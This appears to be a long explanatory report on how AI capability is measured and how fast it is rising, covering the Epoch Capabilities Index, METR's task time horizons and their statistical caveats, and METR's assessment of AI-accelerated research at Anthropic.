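Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but both scores were uncertain by several points, so it is quite possible that no model was better than GPT-4 until a few months later. GPT-5 Pro also overtook GPT-5 by 0.3 points. Models may hold the lead only briefly because progress is fast, but this would also happen if several developers with closely matched models released new versions more often.

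### What a point means

A score of 160 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores, or when the formula is used to convert it into an expected score on a particular benchmark. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

Under the formula, this claim means only that, on any one benchmark, a rise of a given number of points always multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor. If the factor is three, the same rise takes a model from 1% to 3%, from 50% to 75% or from 90% to 96%, depending on where it started. For someone who needs a model to be right at least 95% of the time, only the last of these steps makes it usable. For someone who can easily check answers, the step from 50% to 75% is probably worth the most.

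Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen at a roughly steady rate since the first reasoning models, by about 14 points a year. Because equal gains on the index don't represent equal gains in usefulness, the practical gains may have been speeding up, slowing down or arriving in jumps.

When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure of task length. At that rate, steady growth on the index means exponential growth in task length, but the relationship is only approximate. It implies a 16-fold increase for the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whereas METR's estimates, as listed by Epoch AI, rise about sevenfold, from about 19 minutes to 137 minutes. Both estimates have wide margins of error.

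It is also unclear how well the data determine the distances between models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a separate capability scale from 4,605 scores for 782 models to measure how fast the price of a given level of capability was falling. Ten older benchmarks link the earlier and later models on this scale. Zhu could check nine of them for signs that they worked differently for models released in different years, and found signs in six. Contamination would produce this pattern, but other differences between older and newer models could too.

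When Zhu rebuilt the scale without those six benchmarks, the order of the models hardly changed. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.998, where 1 means an identical order. But the estimated fall in price slowed from about 59% a year to 32% when Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact. With the method Zhu had chosen in advance, which allows for error in those estimates, it slowed from 40% to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance.

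The order of the models therefore seems much more reliable than the spacing between them, and claims about the pace of progress depend on the spacing. The size of the problem may be different for the ECI than for Zhu's scale, but both estimate capability from overlapping benchmark scores in much the same way.

### Is capability one quantity or several?

The ECI gives each model one number, which assumes that a model good at one kind of test tends to be good at the others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, says it is "of course not the case" that a single number cleanly captures capability. Epoch's researchers chose a single number for simplicity, and kept it because the results agreed with expert judgements of the models and with earlier estimates of progress in AI algorithms.

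*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tests the assumption with a technique from the study of human intelligence. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They measure the strength of this tendency with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between test takers. In people, this combination typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

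For 19 AI models on five tests (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems), a general factor accounted for 90% of the variance in scores. Part of this is an effect of time. Later models were better than early ones at everything, so scores on any two tests would rise together even if the skills behind them had little in common. When Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from each test, the share fell to 77%, still well above the human range. Krakauer also cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models, in which a general factor accounted for about 66%.

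The "fall" in the paper's title refers to the first component's shrinking share of the variation among models. On four of the tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Krakauer reads this as a sign that models are beginning to specialise.

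This evidence is weak. The first period has eight models and the last has four, which Krakauer accepts are too few to confirm a second factor. Saturation could also explain the result, because by late 2024 the leading models all scored near the top of tests like GSM8K. More of the remaining differences between them were therefore noise, which lowers correlations whether or not models have specialised. When Krakauer added new models without dropping old ones, the first component stayed above 90% on the same four tests.

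Krakauer also subtracted the general component and found that models that did better than expected on MATH tended to do so on GPQA Diamond, and models that did better than expected on GSM8K tended to do so on HumanEval. Krakauer calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution. Krakauer takes the negative correlations between most of the other pairs as evidence of specialised abilities hidden beneath the general one, but the method itself produces some negative correlation. If five tests contribute about equally to a component, removing it leaves an average correlation of about −0.25 between them, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The two positive pairs are better evidence, though still tentative with only 19 models.

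Zhu's larger dataset shows a similar pattern. Across pairs of the ten linking benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.81, so models that rank high on one usually rank high on another. The weakly correlated pairs all involved GSM8K and older tests of knowledge, which suggests that school arithmetic may be a partly separate skill. Zhu could not look for further dimensions because too few models had scores on the same tests, and leaves open whether capability is one dimension or several.

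Chess puzzles were the clearest exception. Zhu used question-by-question records from five benchmarks to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then compared those estimates with the overall scale. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but for chess puzzles it was only 0.10, so a model's overall score barely predicted how well it solved them.

Zhu's scale and the ECI agree closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across 504 models. But Zhu took the benchmark scores from Epoch's own database, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, provides a more independent comparison. The correlation there was 0.70 in absolute value across 69 models, so the scale also tracks something users notice, though less closely.

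A common factor in benchmark scores doesn't show that models have a single underlying ability. Developers train on much the same internet text and aim for good results on the same well-known tests, and either could make scores rise together. A single number seems to lose fairly little information when used to rank models on the kinds of text and programming tasks that benchmarks cover, but it is a poor guide to a specific skill, especially one that few benchmarks test.

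Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general index. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that 34 benchmarks had to be added for the cybersecurity index, because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. The general score is therefore very indirect evidence of a model's hacking ability.

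### An index with chosen weights

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices, publishes another widely quoted index. Version 5.0.1 combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It differs from the ECI mainly in that the company picks a small set of current tests and decides how much each one counts.

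In version 4.1, from June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 20% of the weight to a test of professional work, 16% to Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a command line, and 6% to GPQA. A gain of 10 percentage points on Terminal-Bench therefore added 1.6 points to a model's total, while the same gain on GPQA added 0.6. A weighted total is easier to follow than the ECI's statistical fit, and the weights can reflect what customers care about, but the company's judgement partly determines the ranking.

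The Artificial Analysis index is less suited to comparisons over several years, because the company replaces tests as models improve and the index's weighted average does not adjust for the change in difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 57 on the index, compared with a median of 44 for similar models. If an older model had scored 57 on an earlier version, that would not mean the two were equally capable.

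## What does a task time horizon measure, and how has it grown?

METR's time horizon is measured in hours of human work, an everyday unit that the Epoch Capabilities Index lacks. It is the length of task at which METR predicts that a model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method. It put the horizon of the best models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at around 50 minutes, and found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

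### Timing people

METR's first task set, TH1, has 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come mostly from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take between one minute and about 30 hours. The other seven come from RE-Bench, a collection of open-ended research problems in machine learning, and take about eight hours each.

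The paper gives examples of tasks of several lengths. A one-minute task is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from example files how data should be converted from one format to another, then write a script to convert it. An eight-hour task is to write custom code for a graphics chip so that a program for testing trading strategies runs about 30 times faster.

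To find these lengths, METR contracts people to attempt the tasks with the same instructions as the AI agents and asks them to work as quickly as possible. According to METR, these people average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be five. If nobody succeeded at a task under timed conditions, a researcher usually estimates its length.

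### From success rates to a horizon

METR then runs an AI agent on every task several times, typically six or eight, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Agents nearly always pass the shortest tasks and mostly fail the longest, with a gradual decline in between. METR describes this decline with a formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function from the previous section. The formula closely resembles the item response theory formula, but it uses measured human time instead of an estimated difficulty. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%.

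For each model, METR's software searches for the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so nine crossword puzzles together count only as much as three unrelated tasks.

The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so the expression β(log h − log t) must equal log 4. Solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

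t = h(1/4)^(1/β)

The table applies this to two imaginary models, each with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The last row uses odds of 19 to one.

| Success rate | Horizon if β = 0.58 | Horizon if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.1 hours | 3 hours |
| 95% | 4.5 minutes | 38 minutes |

Two models can therefore have the same 50% horizon but differ greatly in reliability. The ratio between 80% and 50% horizons also varies among real models. In the original paper, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about a tenth as long.

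### What a 12-hour horizon means

The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult tasks are for people, so METR rejects the common reading that an AI with a 12-hour horizon can work unattended for 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, and an agent that works four times as fast as a person would finish a 12-hour task in three hours. Running for days without producing anything useful would not lengthen an agent's horizon.

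A series of short tasks doesn't count as one long task. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks on which a model's success rate varies a lot. GPT-5's horizon was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every run, failed about a third on every run and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again would therefore help with only some of the tasks it fails.

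The contractors who provide METR's human times are also new to the task, much like a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project, and METR accepts that they probably take longer than an expert would in a normal job. When Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small number of real changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held generally, a 12-hour task would take someone who knew the project between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

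Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons there are very different, so a figure from this suite does not apply to office work in general. The tasks are also tidier than most real jobs.

### The series since 2019

In January 2026, METR replaced TH1 with a larger suite, TH1.1 (METR, 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then retested 14 of the 33 models it had tested earlier, so several models have a horizon on each suite.

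The series starts with GPT-2, from 2019. Extrapolating back from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the long-run growth rate puts GPT-2's horizon at about two seconds. The table shows later models.

| Model | Released | Horizon on TH1 | Horizon on TH1.1 | Interval on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 s | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | about 40 min | – |
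| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | about 6 h | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
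| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | about 16 h | – |

Most of these figures are METR's estimates from January 2026. The figures for GPT-3.5, o1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee's April list of METR's estimates, and the figure for Mythos comes from Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. In March, METR corrected an error that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a fifth, so the January figures for the newest models are somewhat too high.

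The same GPT-5 model had a 55% longer horizon on the new suite than on the old one, while GPT-4's horizon was 35% shorter. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance, and only slightly to the new testing software it adopted at the same time. The estimated growth rate also increased, because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose.

| Models included | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
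|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6-fold a year) | 196 days (3.6-fold a year) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6-fold a year) | 131 days (6.9-fold a year) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10-fold a year) | 89 days (17-fold a year) |

The two figures in the top row agree partly because METR didn't rerun the models from before 2023 and used their TH1 results in both. For models since 2023, the TH1 interval (129 to 211 days) overlaps the TH1.1 interval (107 to 161 days). METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend. Anyone quoting a doubling time therefore needs to say which suite and years it covers. The shorter doubling times in the lower rows could mean that progress sped up, but this one series isn't enough to tell.

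In November 2026, METR published another update, on public models' abilities that could help speed up AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these abilities are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

An outside estimate from the same month is much higher than the 12 and 16 hours measured on TH1.1. Naam cites a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that puts the most powerful available models at 30 to 40 hours. Todd converted scores on Anthropic's capability index into task lengths, so his estimate depends on the older relationship between scores and task lengths still holding.

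### How certain is the figure for Claude Opus 4.6?

When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours, far longer than that of any earlier model. METR later published a research note showing that other reasonable analysis choices gave quite different horizons for the same model.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As first reported | 14.5 h |
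| After METR's correction | 12 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| All tasks, adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

The correction fixed a mistake in the curve fitting. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software included a penalty that grew with the square of the slope, which made the fitted curves flatter than the data supported. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, and flattening its curve moves the point where it crosses 50% towards longer tasks. For weak models, flattening moves that point towards shorter tasks. The mistake therefore made the difference between old and new models look larger than it was.

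The interval of 5 to 66 hours comes from bootstrapping. METR draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from its own data, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve to each new sample. The interval shows how much the horizon varies between samples. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence to set an upper limit. David Rein, a researcher at METR, stressed to readers that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

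This interval mostly reflects how much the estimate might change with a different set of tasks. Two models tested on the same tasks share much of that uncertainty, so their ranking can be reliable even when their intervals overlap. Opus 4.6 is quite likely better at these tasks than Opus 4.5, but it is much less clear whether its horizon is twice as long.

Failures on very easy tasks have a large effect on the fitted curve. The curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a task that takes a few seconds, but models occasionally do. If the curve gives a failure a chance of one in 1,000, that failure counts against the fit about ten times as heavily as a failure on a task with even odds. The fitting software therefore produces a flatter curve to reduce this penalty, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon.

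METR demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. METR also tried about ten other ways of drawing the curve. For Opus 4.6, the horizons from the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% level and 2 at the 80% level, and most gave a shorter 50% horizon than METR's standard method.

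The drop to about seven hours on private tasks has a different cause. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five of its RE-Bench tasks, so a model could have seen these tasks in training. Including them hardly changes the result for most models. But Opus 4.6 passed four of the RE-Bench tasks in 86% to 100% of runs, whereas Opus 4.5 had passed the same four in none to half of its runs. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR therefore suspects that the scores are genuine and that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

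### Too few long tasks

Most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). TH1.1 more than doubled the number of longer tasks, but METR had successfully timed people on only 5 of the 31 TH1.1 tasks rated at eight hours or more. The other 26 lengths are estimates. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

TH1 had 170 tasks, 14 of them rated at eight hours or more. The Decoder's article on Claude Opus 4.5 mentions the criticism that the test "only covers 14 samples", which is true only of those longest tasks. The additions in TH1.1 made the estimate for Opus 4.5 more precise, lowering its upper limit from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

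Human times are also noisy. METR compared different people's times on the same task and calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. For researchers' estimates, the factor is about four, so a task estimated at eight hours could really be a two-hour task. Averaging several people's times reduces the noise, but most of the long tasks don't have several times to average.

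If researchers overestimate how long some tasks take and underestimate others, the errors don't simply cancel. The tasks with the longest recorded times will tend to be overestimated, so a model that passes them gets credit for harder work than it did. This mainly affects the strongest models, because weaker ones fail those tasks anyway.

METR estimated in two ways how much errors in the human times inflate the horizons. Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task cut recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. The second method added artificial errors to the human times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated backwards to guess the horizons with no errors. This method produced the adjusted figures in the table above. The adjustment is very rough, and METR could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. Still, nearly all of these checks point to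 a horizon below 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and all the results fall within the published interval.

On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1. Above that length, the result depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on tasks the model has tried.

The 80% horizon was still within the range that the suite could measure. Naam's version of METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of about four hours for Mythos, whereas METR's corrected results for Opus 4.6 imply one of a little over an hour. The 50% horizons are roughly 16 hours for Mythos and 12 for Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon therefore more than tripled while the 50% horizon seemed to rise by a third, so the headline 50% figure does not show most of the improvement in reliability. The horizons imply slopes of about 1 for Mythos and 0.6 for Opus 4.6, close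 to those of the two imaginary models in the worked example.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty for AI?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), which reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, using one curve for all the models. The most detailed version of their analysis also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

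Overall, the time a task took people predicted its difficulty for AI well. But difficulty rose only slightly between tasks of about two minutes and tasks of about 30. If all tasks in this range were equally hard, a slight improvement could raise a model's horizon from below two minutes to above 30. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than a jump from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

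Most of the tenfold rise from GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes to o1's of about 40 falls in the flat stretch, so it probably represents less improvement than the ninefold rise from o1 to GPT-5.2 over the following year. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their curves predicted results on held-out data better than METR's did.

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis and METR's agree on more than they dispute. In a research note published months earlier, METR had already called human time a very imperfect proxy for difficulty and listed this among the biggest sources of uncertainty. METR had also found that giving all models the same slope predicted held-out results better than its standard method, and Nguyen and Fithian used that version as their baseline. METR had tried flexible curves too, but fitted a separate one to each model, which probably left too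 little data for each curve.

Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement. The flat stretch is an example of this for time horizons.

### Objections to the human sample

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's results rest on tasks unlike real work and on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". There were 800 attempts in total, but Nguyen and Fithian report that a typical task had only about four, and that experts set the times for 29% of tasks. METR describes its contractors as skilled professionals, which answers the concern about their competence but not about whether they were representative. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, notes that one of METR's authors has responded to critics of the method and maintains that the central findings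 hold.

A biased sample matters less if the bias is the same for short and long tasks. If METR's contractors took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would still be correct. A tenfold error of this kind would equal about 3.3 doublings, so at one doubling every seven months, it would shift the dates at which models reach a given horizon by about two years. Kwa and colleagues rely on this point when they say that their broad conclusion would hold even with a tenfold error.

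A bias that grows with task length is more serious because it would also change the measured growth rate. METR's data cannot rule out such a bias, since the short tasks have measured times but most of the longest tasks have estimated ones. This seems to be the strongest version of Witkin's complaint about the sample, and it applies mainly to models from 2026.

METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths. In the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST tasks. If slower workers were more likely to give up, the calculated task lengths would be too short and the horizons too low. This bias would be in the opposite direction to the one in the longest estimates. METR says its model does not yet account for it.

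### Is 50% too low a bar?

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, responded to the excitement over Mythos by noting that a model can have a 16-hour horizon and still fail half the time on tasks of that length. Reliability is the main problem for many uses, and Marcus notes that there are no published horizons at 95% or 99% success. He also rejected the claim that Mythos had "broken" the chart, because METR's tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80% success, and the four-hour figure for Mythos supports this.

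METR replies that horizons at 50% and 80% have grown at very similar rates, and that it expects the same at higher levels. It does not publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be extremely sensitive to mistakes in the tests. One faulty task in 50 would keep a perfect model below 99%.

The formula gives a horizon for any success rate. In the table of two imaginary models, for example, a 12-hour horizon falls to 4.5 minutes at 95%. But these figures come from the part of the curve where METR found a poor fit, so they cannot fill the gap that Marcus identified. METR's expectation about higher reliability is plausible, though the results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos show that the two published horizons can change quite differently from one model to the next.

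A 50% success rate is close to that of METR's human testers, who passed 51% of their attempts at HCAST tasks, though some may have given up on tasks they could have finished with more time.

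## Has the pace of improvement increased?

The shorter doubling times in METR's recent data could mean that AI progress has sped up. This claim can mean that the best models began to improve faster in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared, or that progress sped up again from late 2025 because developers were using AI to build their next models. The evidence for the first speedup is public and fairly strong. Much of the evidence for the second comes from inside Anthropic, which has kept most of it confidential.

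### The change in 2024

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures of capability. The first was its own index, the ECI. The second was the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which follows a straight line when the doubling time is constant and bends upward when doubling gets faster. The third combined results from several mathematics tests. The fourth came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that a model must solve by writing code.

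Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, which represents a constant pace. Another was two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A third was a line that could bend once if the data justified it. The remaining five were smooth curves that steepen at different rates, the most extreme of which reaches infinity on a definite date.

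A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a rigid one, so Epoch judged the curves on later data left out of the fit. For the ECI, it first fitted them to models released up to June 2024 and measured their prediction error over the following six months. It then added the next data point, refitted the curves and repeated the test until the data ran out. Epoch also checked whether dropping a single model would change which curve ranked first. The main conclusions held when it used only the large numbered releases, and when it filled in scores for the days between releases.

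Three of the four measures showed strong signs of a speed-up, and the pair of separate lines predicted those three best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level than the others and then improved two to three times as fast. Some of the smooth curves predicted individual measures about as well, so the study is better evidence that the pace rose than of how it rose. All three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

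On WeirdML, the single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real change.

The cause of the speed-up in the other three measures is also unclear. Within the same few months, developers began to use more computing power for each answer, trained models to write out their reasoning, and relied more on reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful attempts. Epoch's data cannot separate the effects of these changes.

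*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, suggests that growth in reinforcement learning explains the faster rise in time horizons and that the effect is temporary. A developer that devotes 1% of its computing budget to reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold, but one that already devotes half can at most double it. The analysis predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but the ECI shows no sign of this so far. Epoch AI extended the index's trend for reasoning models to November 2026 and got a score of about 168, with a 90% range of roughly 165 to 174. GPT-6.2 Astra, released that month, scored 174 in a later fit of the index.

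### Why Epoch AI has two pairs of rates

Epoch has published two estimates of how fast the best ECI score rose before and after the change. They differ because the analyses fitted different trend lines to different data.

| | Earlier analysis | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered by the trends | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
| Shape of the trend | One line with a bend | Two separate lines |
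| What separates the two rates | A date, 8 April 2024 | Whether the model is a reasoning model |
| Slower rate | 8.3 points a year | about 6 points a year |
| Faster rate | 15.5 points a year | about 14 points a year |

Much of the difference between the faster rates probably comes from the shape of the fitted lines. In the later analysis, the line for reasoning models starts at 137.3 in September 2024, compared with about 132.6 on the line for other models at that date. This one-off jump of nearly 5 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, but it isn't counted in either slope. The earlier analysis required the two parts of its line to meet, so any jump had to appear as a steeper slope.

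The same requirement may explain why the earlier analysis puts the bend in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Because the line cannot jump, it has to steepen early to reach the higher scores in time. The date is also very uncertain, as Epoch AI gives a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

The slower rates differ partly because the later analysis starts with GPT-4. In the earlier data, the best score rose by nearly 17 points in the 15 months before GPT-4 but by less than one point in the year after it, so leaving out the first period lowers the average. However, Epoch reports that its conclusions hardly change without pre-2023 models, so the start date cannot fully explain the difference.

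The two pairs are compatible within their margins of error. For the earlier analysis, the 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points a year before the bend and 13 to 18 after it. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after working on the assessment with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. A blog post by thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the report at length and lists what METR could see, including test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used in training, internal staff surveys, counts of code written and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

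METR's main measurement is the 1.9-fold speed-up mentioned earlier, in how fast Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's own version of the ECI since October 2025 compared with before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because it also reflects doubts about the index itself.

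OpenAI has reported growth of 16.4 index points a year, whereas METR's 1.9 is the ratio of a later growth rate to an earlier one. OpenAI's figure is not evidence of acceleration without an earlier rate to compare it with.

METR's best guess is that using AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. This is a share of the increase in pace, not of Anthropic's total progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which is a little under two fifths of the current pace. Without that contribution, Anthropic would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

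Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does not yet replace them. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double the gain staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is not the same as the company's overall speed.

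Measures of code output have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies that AI more than doubled each researcher's output. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Even if Kwa is right, progress may not have doubled, because experiments also need computing power.

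The timing seems to fit METR's explanation. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, notes that the speed-up began around when Claude became able to write code for hours by itself. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. How long the speed-up has lasted is stronger evidence of AI's role. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR thinks they cannot explain why it continued for a year.

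### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any nonpublic information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of what might stop the acceleration. Readers can see that Anthropic's scores rose faster but cannot check how METR concluded that AI was the main cause.

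METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team about that judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research.

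METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic's interests were mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome faster progress, but it had also promised stronger security and monitoring once AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one.

Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, so the statement was narrowly accurate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a share offering filing that it has crossed the threshold.

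### How the choice of models changes the slope

Growth rates over short periods depend heavily on where the measurement starts. The table below uses the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. Each row shows the rise from a different record-setting model to Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026.

| Starting model | Released | Score | Average rise to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
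| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 11 points a year |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 16 points a year |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 13 points a year |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 15 points a year |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 18 points a year |

Claude 3 Opus scored almost the same as GPT-4 but came out nearly a year later, so starting with it instead of GPT-4 raises the average from 11 to 16. Moving the start only two months later, from GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro, raises the average from 15 to 18. Someone who compared the first row with the last could report a large acceleration, although both periods end with the same model.

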